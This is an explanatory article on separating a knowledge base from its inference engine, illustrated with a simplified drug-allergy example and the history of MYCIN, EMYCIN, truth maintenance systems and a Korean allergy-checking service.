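# Separating a knowledge base from inference procedures: how to update, correct and explain a knowledge-based system

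## What a knowledge base is, and the drug-allergy example used throughout

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that stores information about a subject as explicit statements, separate from the general procedure that draws conclusions from them. The statements are the knowledge base and the procedure is the inference engine. People change the system's behavior by editing the statements, without changing the engine. Researchers in artificial intelligence proposed this arrangement in the late 1950s, built it into medical and industrial "expert systems" in the 1970s and 1980s, and still study it under the name knowledge representation and reasoning.

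The statements in a knowledge base are either facts or rules. A fact concerns particular things, such as "Ana is allergic to penicillins". A rule is a general if-then statement from which new facts follow, such as "if a patient is allergic to a class of drugs, then every drug in that class is unsuitable for the patient". Neither kind specifies when it should be used. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the field's key idea that a knowledge base describes its subject "without specifying how information is to be used". The paper contrasts this with the procedural style of most software, such as operating systems, in which specific commands determine what the program can do.

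### Two programs that print colours

The difference shows up in two tiny programs that Brachman and Levesque (2004), in the textbook *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, wrote in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each takes the name of a thing and prints its colour. Put into English, the first program looks like this:

```
asked about snow:            print "It's white."
asked about grass:           print "It's green."
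asked about the sky:         print "It's yellow."
asked about anything else:   print "Beats me."
```

The second has a short procedure and, below it, five statements:

```
asked about X:               look for a colour of X and print it
if there is none:            print "Beats me."

snow is white
the sky is yellow
a thing has the colour of whatever it is made of
grass is made of vegetation
vegetation is green
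```

Brachman and Levesque describe the two programs as identical in behaviour. This is true for snow, grass and the sky, including the error about the sky, but only the second program has an answer for "vegetation". The second is also the only one with a knowledge base. Under the textbook's test, which comes from the philosopher Brian Smith, an outsider must be able to read the stored structures as claims about the world, and the system must behave as it does because of them. "Snow is white" meets both conditions, since it makes a claim and deleting it stops the program from printing "white". The snow line in the first program affects the output just as much, but it is an instruction to print. The difference does not come from using a logical language, since both programs are in Prolog.

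Suppose the sky's colour has to be corrected from yellow to blue. In the first program, the programmer finds the instruction for the sky and changes the sentence it prints to "It's blue." In the second, the programmer changes "the sky is yellow" to "the sky is blue". Both corrections take one line, so the knowledge base has no advantage until the same information is used a second time. Brachman and Levesque suggest adding a routine that lists everything of a given colour, or one that paints a picture. Under the first design, each new routine needs its own line about the sky, so three routines need three corrections, and a programmer who misses one may end up with a program that prints "blue" and paints yellow. Under the second design, all the routines look up the same statement, so the programmer corrects it only once.

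In the second program, the colour of grass follows from three statements together, although no single statement gives it. This relation is called entailment. A set of statements entails another statement if that statement must be true whenever everything in the set is true. In lecture slides for the textbook, Brachman and Levesque (2005) give the formal version. S ⊨ α ("S entails α") holds if and only if every interpretation that makes all of S true also makes α true, where an interpretation specifies what things exist and which of them each word applies to. The engine has no access to what "grass" meant to the person who typed it. It doesn't need this access because the definition covers every interpretation, including the intended one. As a result, even connections that are obvious to any reader have to appear as statements. "Fido is a dog" does not entail "Fido is a mammal" until someone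 adds that all dogs are mammals.

A knowledge base can also entail facts that a simple engine does not derive. The slides describe three stacked blocks, the top one green and the bottom one not green, with no colour given for the middle one. There must be a green block directly on top of a non-green block. If the middle block is green, it sits on the non-green bottom one; if it is not, the green top one sits on it. An engine that only chains if-then rules from known facts would miss this, because the facts do not include the middle block's colour. Logicians call an engine sound if it derives only what the knowledge base entails, and complete if it derives everything the knowledge base entails. Practical engines often give up completeness for speed, and some deliberately make reasonable guesses that the knowledge base does not entail.

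### Choosing a drug for Ana

Allergies are a stock illustration in this literature. The textbook has a patient who is allergic to one medication, plus the general statement that anyone allergic to it is also allergic to a second. Neither statement alone settles whether the patient may have the second medication, but together they do. Delgrande and colleagues imagine a system explaining that it withheld an effective drug because the patient is allergic to the class the drug belongs to. The example below combines the two. Its knowledge base holds eight facts:

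- F1: Ana has strep throat.
- F2: Ana is allergic to penicillins.
- F3: Amoxicillin is a penicillin.
- F4: Cephalexin is a cephalosporin.
- F5: Penicillins cross-react with cephalosporins.
- F6: Amoxicillin treats strep throat.
- F7: Cephalexin treats strep throat.
- F8: Clindamycin treats strep throat.

The knowledge base also contains three rules. Cross-reactivity, which appears in F5 and the first rule, means that a patient allergic to one substance is also allergic to another. A drug is contraindicated for a patient if the patient should not receive it.

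- R1: If a patient is allergic to class A, and A cross-reacts with class B, then the patient is allergic to class B.
- R2: If a patient is allergic to a class, and a drug belongs to that class, then the drug is contraindicated for the patient.
- R3: If a patient has an illness, and a drug treats that illness, and the drug is not shown to be contraindicated for the patient, then the drug is a candidate for the patient.

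In logical notation, R1 is "for all p, A and B, allergic(p, A) ∧ crossreacts(A, B) → allergic(p, B)". It has the same form as the colour rule about what things are made of, and one engine could run both because it contains nothing specific to drugs or colours.

The example greatly simplifies medicine, and F5 is outdated. A physician choosing an antibiotic also weighs the patient's age, sex and kidney function, the severity of the disease, and whether the drug must be given by mouth or by vein. The example only separates candidate drugs from the rest and has no way to rank the candidates.

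Suppose a doctor asks which drugs are candidates for Ana. The engine starts from R3, the only rule that produces candidates, and tries to satisfy its conditions. F1 gives the illness, and F6, F7 and F8 give three drugs to check.

1. Amoxicillin is a penicillin (F3) and Ana is allergic to penicillins (F2), so R2 makes it contraindicated. R3 does not apply.
2. Cephalexin is a cephalosporin (F4). No stored fact mentions an allergy to cephalosporins, so the engine looks for a rule that could produce one and finds R1. F2 and F5 satisfy its two conditions, which yields a new fact: Ana is allergic to cephalosporins. R2 then makes cephalexin contraindicated, and R3 fails again.
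3. For clindamycin, R2 would need a class, and the knowledge base gives none. The engine runs out of ways to show that the drug is contraindicated, so R3 applies and clindamycin becomes a candidate.

Only clindamycin is left. The knowledge base entails that amoxicillin and cephalexin are contraindicated, meaning that both conclusions are true in any world where the facts and R1 and R2 are true. It does not entail that clindamycin is safe for Ana. Clindamycin passes because the engine found nothing against it. Treating a statement as false when the engine cannot derive it is called negation as failure. This rests on what Delgrande and colleagues call the closed world assumption, which ordinary relational databases also use to handle "not". If Ana once reacted badly to clindamycin and nobody recorded it, the program will still offer her the drug.

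The engine must finish looking for contraindications before it applies R3. If it had stopped after finding no recorded cephalosporin allergy, it would have listed cephalexin as a candidate. F5 applies in only one direction, although "cross-react" sounds mutual in ordinary English. R1 carries an allergy from the first class named in F5 to the second, so a patient with a recorded allergy to cephalosporins would still get amoxicillin as a candidate. To cover the reverse, an editor has to add either a ninth fact or a rule that makes cross-reaction mutual.

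### From McCarthy's advice taker to MYCIN

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program called the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense*, which he presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in December 1958 and published in the proceedings the following year. Its main advantage, McCarthy (1959) wrote, would be that its behaviour was "improvable merely by making statements to it", by someone who needed little or no knowledge of its internal workings. The program, which did not yet exist, would hold a list of sentences in a formal language, deduce immediate consequences from them, and carry out any order it deduced.

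McCarthy wanted programs that could learn. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to different features of a position, but no scheme of the time could have discovered a strategic principle such as "the opposition" in checkers. McCarthy thought this was because small, interesting changes in behaviour had no simple expression inside those programs. He argued that before a program could learn something, it "must first be capable of being told it". Sentences that describe a situation suit this better than sentences that give instructions. Their meaning depends less on the order in which they arrive, which makes it easier to add afterthoughts, and they combine with what the program already holds. He acknowledged that a procedure runs faster when someone has already laid it out as a series of instructions.

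In the discussion printed with the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel assigned it to a proposed "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". More seriously, he asked how a machine that stored millions of facts would pick out the few it needed as premises. He also disputed McCarthy's worked example, in which the program concludes that a person at a desk should walk to the car in order to get to the airport. Bar-Hillel said this conclusion cannot follow when a taxi might be cheaper. McCarthy conceded that practical problems would need a more complex model but held that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the simple one, though neither man had a working program to support his position.

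MYCIN, a working program that a group at Stanford began in 1972 to advise physicians on treating bacterial infections, got round the relevance problem partly by staying small. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the group first planned software that would check prescriptions and warn about bad ones, then realised that it would need expert knowledge of antibiotics to judge a prescription. In a 1972 study of 1,035 consecutive hospital admissions, 340 patients received antibiotics or similar drugs, and a panel of physicians and pharmacists rated only 13% of those treatments as rational. Among 112 patients who needed such a drug but received irrational treatment, 62.5% got one that was wrong for their condition, and only 2.7% got one they were allergic to.

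MYCIN had to make four decisions in turn: whether the patient has a significant infection, which organism is causing it, which drugs might work against that organism, and which of those drugs is best for this patient. Ana's example covers only a small part of the last decision. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, according to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* and a later editor's note to that chapter. In English, one rule is that if the organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides. The number is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Facts also had certainty factors, so MYCIN could hold several competing identities for one organism at once, which the example about Ana cannot do.

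Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, divides the software into a consultation program, which questions the physician and recommends treatment, an explanation program, which answers questions about the advice, and a knowledge-acquisition program, through which experts update the rules. The knowledge is kept separate from all three programs, with the lasting medical rules in one store and the data about the current patient in another. The engine worked backwards from a goal, as in Ana's case. To identify an organism, it fetched only the rules whose conclusions concern identity, took each unknown condition in those rules as a new goal, and asked the physician when it had no more rules to try. This partly answers Bar-Hillel, since the engine never had to search all its knowledge, but MYCIN had 500 rules on one subject and he was asking about millions of facts on all subjects.

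MYCIN stored a patient's allergies as an attribute that could take several values. The program first picked the most promising drug for each suspected organism, mainly by how likely the organism was to be sensitive to it, and then checked that drug against rules about contraindications, including allergies. If the drug failed this check, the program started the ranking again.

MYCIN's advice was good by the standards of the day. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had eight specialists judge treatments for ten cases of meningitis. MYCIN's choices received an acceptability rating of 65%, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty specialists. This is evidence that MYCIN's rules were good, but not that separating them from the inference engine made them good.

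The separation in MYCIN was also incomplete, although *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* states that no earlier AI program had used so much specialised knowledge "so clearly separated from the inference procedures". The body of each rule was executable code, and Shortliffe notes that an ordinary procedure ranked the drugs, which he hoped to turn into rules eventually. McCarthy (1996) had a deeper objection, that a rule in an expert system holds a fact "only as part of a specific procedure". A person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise, by contrast, can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain one already heard.

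### The claimed advantages, and the cost

Brachman and Levesque, Delgrande and colleagues, and van Melle make much the same case for the separation, and it comes down to three claims. In terms of Ana's prescription they are:

- The system can explain itself. Asked why it withheld cephalexin, it can cite F2, F4 and F5 with R1 and R2. Brachman and Levesque think the word "because" is earned here, since removing one of the statements behind a conclusion would change the behaviour.
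- People can correct it by telling it things. If F5 is wrong, someone deletes F5. Cephalexin then becomes a candidate for Ana and for every other patient in her position, and nobody touches the engine.
- People can extend it. A new drug needs only a few new facts. A new task, such as listing every patient who must not receive amoxicillin, can use F3, R1 and R2 as they stand.

These arguments rest on how such systems are designed. They are easy to verify with eleven statements, which one person can read in a minute, but much less obvious with several hundred rules written by different people. Van Melle claims only that individual rules can change "without drastically affecting the overall performance" of MYCIN, which leaves room for some effect. Delgrande and colleagues say that a knowledge-based system can explain its behaviour "in principle".

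All of them acknowledge that the separation makes a system slower. Brachman and Levesque write that looking up statements and reasoning with them while the program runs "can only slow a system down", compared with building the same information into the procedures that need it. Delgrande and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest route between two points, where a purpose-built algorithm is faster than general inference from a definition of "shortest path". The MYCIN group chose the programming language LISP despite its reputation for being slow and bulky, because they cared more about saving days of development than seconds of running time. Faster hardware does not entirely solve the problem, because for sufficiently expressive languages no procedure can decide in every case whether a knowledge base entails a statement. Designers therefore restrict what the statements can express,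 or accept an engine that misses some conclusions.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that the trade was worth making if the aim is to match human experts. He observed that novices reason from explicit rules, while a chess master looks at the board and sees the move. Brachman and Levesque say they have no definitive answer, but they suspect that explicit statements are worthwhile when nobody can list the tasks in advance. Someone who reads that about half the population of Peru lives in the Andes cannot yet know what the fact will be useful for, so they have to store it in a form they can use for any later task.

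## Deciding what goes into the knowledge base and what stays in the inference engine

Not everything in a program needs to be stored for unforeseen uses. The designer has to decide which parts to write as statements, and the most useful thing to ask is what will change once the program is in use, and who will change it. The MYCIN group started from this concern. One of its design goals, listed in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, was that people could add or correct knowledge "without having to make explicit changes to the program (code) itself". A procedure that follows from this goal has four steps:

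1. List everything that is likely to change, and next to each item the person who will change it.
2. Write each item as a fact or a rule, in words that this person already uses.
3. Leave three jobs to the engine: matching (finding facts that satisfy a rule's conditions), chaining (using one rule's conclusion to satisfy another rule's condition) and search (choosing which rule to try next and when to stop).
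4. Read the engine's code and look for words that belong to the subject. If "penicillin" appears there, some knowledge is still in the wrong place.

For a clinic that runs Ana's program, the list might look like this:

| What changes | Who changes it | How often | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's illness and allergies (F1, F2) | Doctor or nurse | Daily | Facts |
| Drugs, their classes and uses (F3, F4, F6–F8) | Pharmacist | When the stock changes | Facts |
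| Which classes cross-react (F5) | Allergy specialist | When new studies appear | Facts |
| Reasons to withhold or offer a drug (R1–R3) | Committee of physicians | Rarely | Rules |
| How to find the rules that bear on a question | Programmer | Almost never | Engine |

Some knowledge is hard to write as rules. MYCIN's final choice of drugs involved comparing many combinations, and most of that procedure stayed in ordinary code. Strategy, such as which rules to try first, is a borderline case. The MYCIN group found that it could write strategy as rules about other rules, called meta-rules. But MYCIN tried every relevant rule anyway, so meta-rules made little difference, and checking for them took time. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the group's book, says that the one or two medically sensible meta-rules could be built into the ordinary rules.

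### Chaining backwards and forwards

In the earlier walk-through, the engine began with the doctor's question and looked for rules that could answer it. This is backward chaining. A forward-chaining engine begins with the facts and applies every rule that fits, until no rule yields anything new. With Ana's eight facts it goes like this:

1. R1 fits F2 and F5, so Ana is allergic to cephalosporins. R2 fits F2 and F3, so amoxicillin is contraindicated.
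2. The new allergy and F4 now fit R2, so cephalexin is contraindicated.
3. R1 and R2 yield nothing more. Only now does the engine apply R3, which makes clindamycin a candidate.

As in the backward walk-through, the forward engine has to delay R3. If it applied R3 at the start, it would offer Ana cephalexin and have to withdraw the offer one step later.

Forward and backward chaining give the same candidates, but they do different amounts of work at different times. Suppose the pharmacist has listed thirty penicillins. When a nurse records Ana's allergy, a forward engine derives thirty contraindications, most of them for drugs nobody was going to prescribe. A backward engine does nothing until a doctor asks, and then considers only the three drugs that treat strep throat. But if Ana is already taking amoxicillin, the forward engine can raise an alert as soon as the nurse records the allergy.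 Forward chaining also suits tasks where all the data arrive together, as they did for XCON, the program Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its customers' computers.

MYCIN's designers made it work backwards so that physicians would not have to learn a special language for describing a patient. The program asked for the facts it needed, and physicians could usually answer in one word. But they could not volunteer a fact they knew to be important, and they had to answer 50 or 60 questions. The designers added a few forward rules. As soon as a physician entered that a patient was male, for instance, MYCIN recorded that he was not pregnant. Otherwise it might have worked through the early conditions of a rule, asking questions along the way, before reaching a later condition about pregnancy that was bound to fail.

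The direction of chaining can also determine whether a true statement is safe to add. For example, a rule R4 could make cross-reaction mutual, so that if class A cross-reacts with class B, then B cross-reacts with A. A forward engine applies R4 to F5, gets the reverse, applies R4 again, gets F5 back and stops. But if a simple backward engine is given a query about whether anything cross-reacts with a class that the facts do not mention, it uses R4 to reverse the query over and over and never finishes. Plain Prolog behaves this way. MYCIN's programmers had to change their rule interpreter to prevent circular reasoning. The interpreter is the right place for the repair, since the person editing R4 has no reason to know how the engine searches.

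### Whether a statement can change on its own

Statements stored separately can still depend on each other, and the vocabulary they are written in partly determines whether they do. In *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) explain that they meant each MYCIN rule to hold one piece of knowledge and state all the context it needed. Rule writers built conditions by applying 24 ready-made functions, such as SAME and KNOWN, to attributes of 11 kinds of object, such as organisms and drugs. Experts could combine these freely, but the functions were code, so a condition the functions could not express required a programmer.

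Ana's program has a much poorer vocabulary. An allergist could not make it ignore reactions more than ten years old by editing the knowledge base, because the facts have no dates and the rules cannot compare numbers. Whoever chooses the vocabulary therefore decides, often without noticing, which later changes will be edits and which will require programming. A lecturer at MIT, discussing why MYCIN succeeded, listed "having the right abstractions, the right language" as perhaps the most important reason.

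A vocabulary can also be too coarse. Suppose the specialist adds a fact that cephalosporins cross-react with carbapenems, another class of antibiotics. R1 has already inferred that Ana is allergic to cephalosporins, so it now infers that she is allergic to carbapenems too, although nobody has stated that penicillins cross-react with carbapenems and the specialist did not mean to imply it. This happens because "allergic to" covers both reactions Ana has had and allergies the engine has inferred. With separate terms, such as "has reacted to" and "should avoid", R1 could start only from real reactions, and each cross-reaction fact would link only the two classes it names.

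The order of rules matters if the engine stops at the first one that succeeds. Every rule then has an unwritten condition, "and none of the rules above applied", so moving or deleting one can change the meaning of those below it. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, depended on the order of its rules. MYCIN considered all the rules relevant to a hypothesis, and Shortliffe notes that the order of its rule lists was arbitrary and did not affect the advice. The order of the rules did affect the order of MYCIN's questions, which physicians often found unfocused. The order of the conditions inside a rule also affected the questioning.

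Numbers can make rules depend on each other in less visible ways. MYCIN ignored a hypothesis until its certainty rose above 0.2. The group chose this threshold to avoid wasting questions on weak evidence. Two rules that each support streptococcus at 0.1 combine to 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19, so MYCIN still ignores it. A third such rule raises the total to 0.271, and MYCIN starts to consider it. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, rule writers sometimes set their numbers with the threshold in mind. The meaning of those rules therefore depended partly on a constant in the inference engine, and a programmer who raised it from 0.2 to 0.3 would have changed their medical meaning without editing them.

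Negation as failure is the most dangerous of these dependencies for an allergy program, because under R3 an empty allergy record has the same effect as an entry of "no allergies". The program will therefore list amoxicillin as a candidate for any new patient whose allergy record the clinic has not filled in.

In MYCIN, by contrast, a value stayed unknown if the rules could not establish it. An expert who wanted a default had to write a rule that supplied it when the value was still unknown after an attempt to establish it, so people could see, question and edit the default. The interpreter tried these rules only after all the others, for the same reason that a forward engine has to keep R3 until last. MYCIN's conditions also distinguished two kinds of "not". NOTSAME held when the certainty of a value was 0.2 or less, including when there was no evidence at all, while THOUGHTNOT held only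 when the certainty was below −0.2, meaning there was evidence against the value.

R3 uses the weaker kind. Switching to the stronger one would be impractical, because it would block every drug until somebody recorded evidence that it was safe for Ana. A better repair is to add a condition to R3, "and the patient's allergy history is complete", and to have a nurse enter that as a fact after asking the patient. If the fact is missing, the program offers no drug and someone has to ask. In the sample consultation that Davis and colleagues print, MYCIN asks, as question 47, whether the patient has had a significant allergic reaction to any antimicrobial drug. The repair still relies on the nurse asking, but the assumption is now in a statement that people can read.

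### Editing one statement, then replacing them all

A designer can check the division with two tests. The easier one is to edit a statement without changing the code and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Ana's program passes because deleting F5 has the expected effect and restoring it reverses the change. The test should include patients other than Ana, because the edit may have unintended effects.

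The harder test is to keep the engine and replace the whole knowledge base. The MYCIN group believed that its engine would pass, and in the fall of 1974 van Melle tried it. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes how he took the circuit of a car horn from a 1975 Pontiac service manual and wrote fifteen rules for finding faults in it. One rule was to replace the relay if the horn was dead, the relay clicked when someone pressed the button, and a test lamp at one terminal stayed dark. The engine ran these rules. It was an easy case, with no uncertainty and only one object to reason about, but it exposed medical assumptions in the code, where programmers had occasionally written "organism" when they meant "cause".

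The cleaned-up engine became EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN". In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore describe two programs that they and their colleagues built with it. SACON advised engineers on how to set up a complicated program for structural analysis, for example to study metal fatigue in an aircraft wing. Its 170 rules took about two months of an expert's time to formulate and about as long again to implement and test, or roughly four hours a rule. CLOT, which diagnosed bleeding disorders, had 63 rules and took three days and about 60 person-hours, or about one hour a rule. Neither project required significant reprogramming of the engine's facilities, although work on SACON revealed a few more traces of medicine, mostly in the wording of prompts.

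The two projects show that an engine built for infections could run rules about aircraft wings, but these figures do not establish how much time the separation saved. SACON's estimate leaves out meetings and problem formulation, and there is no matching figure for building either program from scratch. CLOT was quicker to build partly because EMYCIN's editing tools had improved since SACON. Its knowledge also came from a third-year medical student, and no specialist had refined it.

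PUFF interpreted lung-function tests at a hospital in San Francisco. The hospital's physicians had tried to write down an algorithm for reading the tests and found it difficult. With EMYCIN they had a small working system within a few months, and it grew to 64 rules. *PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983) reports a comparison of diagnoses on 144 new cases, counting two as agreeing if they differed by at most one degree of severity. The system agreed with the physician who had supplied its knowledge in 96% of diagnoses and with an outside physician in 89%, while the two physicians agreed with each other in 92%. PUFF went into routine use in 1979 and had interpreted more than 4,000 cases by the time of the paper. However, changing one rule sometimes affected others in ways that nobody had anticipated.

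An inference engine with no medical words in it can still contain assumptions about the kind of problem it will solve. EMYCIN assumed a fixed set of data, a fixed list of possible answers and a search for evidence for or against each answer, so it did not suit every subject. Diagnosis fits this pattern, as did SACON's choice among 36 kinds of analysis, but planning does not, nor does monitoring a patient whose data keep arriving. The group abandoned the framework for VM and ONCOCIN, two later medical programs that needed tight control over the sequence of steps, because adapting it would have meant rethinking all its parts.

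### An allergy-checking service in Korea

Ana's problem arises on a national scale in a drug-allergy checking service that the Korean government launched in March 2021. Jung, Bae and colleagues designed it for hospitals and clinics that lacked the money or expertise to build their own, and describe it in *Shared Interoperable Clinical Decision Support Service for Drug-Allergy Interaction Checks* (2022). Before a doctor signs a prescription, the hospital's record system sends the drugs and the patient's allergies to the service, which returns a warning or nothing. By December 2021, 67 providers had run 1,008,357 checks for 114,694 patients, and 33,504 checks (3.32%) had produced warnings.

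The knowledge sits in database tables, one each for drugs, drug classes, ingredients and cross-reactive allergens, with further tables that link them. The rule engine is a separate component that makes three checks in a fixed sequence:

1. Do the allergen and the prescribed drug share a product or an ingredient?
2. Do they belong to the same class of drugs or ingredients?
3. Are they known to cross-react?

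If Ana's doctor prescribed amoxicillin, the class check would catch it. Cephalexin would pass the ingredient and class checks but fail the cross-reaction check. The drug and class tables hold the content of F3 and F4, and the cross-reaction table holds the content of F5. The content of R1 and R2 is in the sequence of checks, not in any table.

What goes into the knowledge base determines what an editor can change. A pharmacist can add a new drug by entering its code, ingredients and class, and all three checks then cover it. A specialist who decides that two classes do not cross-react can remove the link between them, which stops the resulting warnings at every participating hospital at once. Such edits have large effects, since cross-reaction accounted for 43.55% of the warnings in an analysis of 29 of the hospitals from May to August 2021, more than either of the other checks. In the same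 period, doctors changed only 9.07% of the prescriptions that had triggered a warning.

Adding a different kind of reason for a warning to the Korean service would take a programmer. Suppose the specialists wanted to warn about cross-reactions only in patients whose earlier reaction was severe. In Ana's program they would record the severity as a fact and add a condition to R1. In the Korean service, the checks as Jung and colleagues describe them only compare allergens with drugs, so someone would have to rewrite the cross-reaction check. The service therefore passes the test of editing one statement if the statement is a row in a table, but it fails the test of replacing the knowledge base, because its engine could not be reused for a different problem such as diagnosing a car horn.

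That may be a reasonable trade-off, because drugs and their classes change constantly while the three reasons for a warning rarely change. A fixed sequence is also easy to check and fast to run. Following step 1 of the procedure would lead to the same choice if the designers expected nobody to revise the reasons.

Missing records remain a problem. Korea had no national code for allergies, and most providers stored them as free text, which the service could not match against its tables. Doctors had to look up each allergy in a proprietary list of codes before the check could use it. If a doctor skipped this step, the service found no match and gave no alert, just as it did for a patient without allergies. The service gave no alert in 974,853 checks, and that count does not separate the two cases.

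### What the separation costs in speed

An engine that interprets statements has to find the relevant ones each time it runs. R2, for example, needs an allergy to a class and a drug in the same class. In a hospital with 100,000 recorded allergies and 5,000 drugs, an engine that tried every pair would make 500 million comparisons. Indexing is the simplest remedy. If the engine keeps a list of the drugs in each class, it can go straight from "penicillins" to the drugs on that list. MYCIN kept a similar index of its rules, adding each new rule automatically, so it could fetch only the rules relevant to its current goal.

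Current rule engines go further and compile the rules into a structure made for fast matching. Drools, an open-source engine written in Java, builds a network in which rules share the conditions they have in common. The idea comes from the Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy developed in the 1970s. Drools now uses a successor called Phreak, which also postpones work on a rule until the rule has some chance of applying. In Ana's program, R1 and R2 both begin "if a patient is allergic to a class", so the network tests that condition once for both and stores the matches. When a nurse enters a new allergy, the engine passes that fact alone through the network, without comparing all the old facts with all the rules again. Storing the partial matches takes extra memory.

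The most drastic remedy is to translate the rules into ordinary code, as the PUFF team did by hand. EMYCIN ran on a large research computer at Stanford that was unsuitable for daily hospital work, so the team rewrote the rules as BASIC procedures for the hospital's own machine. EMYCIN's simple way of reasoning made this feasible, and the hospital's staff could maintain the result, which grew to 400 rules. But there were now two versions of the knowledge, and Aikins and colleagues report that they became incompatible, so a change to one was sometimes difficult to make in the other. The translation made the system faster but lost the advantage that had justified writing the knowledge as separate statements.

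Drools generates its compiled form from the rule file, so people edit only that file, but they still have to wait for an edit to take effect. *Major Lessons from This Work* warns that a knowledge base that needs long compilation before anyone can try it "cannot grow easily or rapidly", because experts improve rules by changing them and watching what happens on real cases. It makes sense to interpret the rules while people are still revising them, and to compile them automatically once they go into daily use.

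## Adding and removing facts and rules

An edit isn't complete until the engine has also updated the conclusions it drew from the old statements. With Ana's eight facts, the engine can rederive every conclusion from scratch. A forward-chaining engine that has stored millions of conclusions needs a way to find the few that an edit affects. Finding them is easy when someone adds a statement that only R1 and R2 use, and harder when someone removes one. R3 makes additions harder too, because a new statement can invalidate existing conclusions.

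### Adding a statement

Adding a statement to a knowledge base never cancels a conclusion that the knowledge base already entailed. Any interpretation that makes the enlarged knowledge base true also makes the original one true, along with everything the original entailed. Logicians call this property monotonicity: if S ⊨ α, then S ∪ T ⊨ α for any set of statements T.

R1 and R2 are monotonic. Suppose the clinic learns of Ana's penicillin allergy (F2) only after entering the other seven facts. The engine keeps everything it has stored and works outwards from F2:

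1. It puts F2 on a list of new facts.
2. It applies every rule that has at least one condition matching a fact on the list. Matches for the other conditions can come from any stored fact.
3. It stores the conclusions it did not already have, and these become the new list.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a round yields nothing new.

For Ana, two rounds produce the inferred allergy and the two contraindications from the earlier forward-chaining example. Database researchers call this procedure semi-naive evaluation. When a rule is added, the engine first runs it over all the stored facts, then continues the same way.

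R3 doesn't fit this procedure. Before the clinic entered F2, the engine could not rule out any drug, so all three were candidates. Adding F2 removes amoxicillin and cephalexin as candidates. Reasoning is non-monotonic when adding information can invalidate an earlier conclusion, and every rule that uses negation as failure makes this possible.

Engines control this by sorting rules into layers. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) follows the standard scheme, in which a rule's conclusion must belong to a later layer than anything the rule requires to be absent. R1 and R2 can therefore share the first layer, and R3 goes in the second. Layering generalises the delay that R3 needed in the earlier walk-throughs. Some sets of rules cannot be layered this way. For example, if one rule makes cephalexin a candidate whenever clindamycin is not one, and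 another makes clindamycin a candidate whenever cephalexin is not one, each conclusion would have to be in a later layer than the other.

### Removing a statement

From F1–F8, a forward engine stores four conclusions. The brackets give the support record of each one, that is, the facts and rules from which the engine derived it:

- C1: Ana is allergic to cephalosporins (F2, F5, R1).
- C2: Amoxicillin is contraindicated for Ana (F2, F3, R2).
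- C3: Cephalexin is contraindicated for Ana (C1, F4, R2).
- C4: Clindamycin is a candidate for Ana (F1, F8, R3, and the absence of a contraindication).

If someone deletes F5 and does nothing else, C1 and C3 stay in the store with nothing behind them. But the engine can't safely delete everything F5 helped to produce, because a conclusion may have a second source. *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) gives this as the reason why removal is so much more involved than addition. There are four common ways of dealing with it:

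| Method | What the engine stores | Work when someone removes F5 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything | Conclusions | Derives every conclusion again | Slow for a large knowledge base |
| Derive on request | No conclusions | None | A new search for every question |
| Keep support records | Conclusions and their records | Re-examines what depends on F5 | Memory, and care with circular support |
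| Delete and rederive | Conclusions | Deletes what depends on F5, then restores what still holds | May delete a lot only to restore it |

Deriving conclusions on request is backward chaining, which can't leave outdated conclusions behind. The other methods are correct if they give the same result as recomputing everything. For example, when Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested a new update algorithm in *Incremental Maintenance of DatalogMTL Materialisations* (2025), they checked after every run that its result matched one rebuilt from scratch.

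### Truth maintenance systems

McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces the idea of a separate module for support records to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT. Doyle published the design the next year as a "truth maintenance system". Doyle (1983) preferred "reason maintenance" as a less deceptive name, which fits better because the module tracks reasons and cannot determine what is true.

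The inference engine reports each conclusion it draws to the module, along with the conclusion's support record, which Doyle called a justification. The module marks a statement "in" if the system currently believes it and "out" if it does not. Each record lists the statements that must be in and, separately, those that must be out. R3 needs the second list. The record for C4, for example, requires F1, F8 and R3 to be in and "clindamycin is contraindicated for Ana" to be out. Being out means only that the system has no reason to believe the statement.

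When someone removes F5, the module goes through these steps:

1. It marks F5 out and collects every statement whose status could depend on it. These are C1, C3 and "cephalexin is a candidate", which is currently out because C3 is in.
2. It clears the status of all the statements it has collected.
3. It looks for a valid record for each one, meaning a record whose first list is all in and whose second list is all out. C1's only record needs F5, so C1 goes out, and C3 goes out with it.
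4. The record for "cephalexin is a candidate" needs F1, F7 and R3 in and C3 out. It is now valid, so cephalexin comes back.

Support must also not be circular. Suppose the knowledge base contains R4, the rule that makes cross-reaction mutual. Ana's penicillin allergy then has two supports: the entry F2 and a derivation from her cephalosporin allergy, which is itself derived from the penicillin allergy. If a doctor deletes F2 as a mistake, each allergy still has a record that cites the other. A module that checked only whether a record remained would keep both allergies permanently. Doyle's system requires the chain of support to end in something that does not depend on the conclusion.

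Step 4 also assumes that the engine had reported a record for cephalexin. If the engine had stopped processing R3 as soon as it found C3, it would have reported nothing, and the module would have had no record to switch back on. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, reviews four ways of filling such gaps and finds none fully satisfactory. The simplest is to run the rules again from the start and look up the results of any steps that take a lot of computation.

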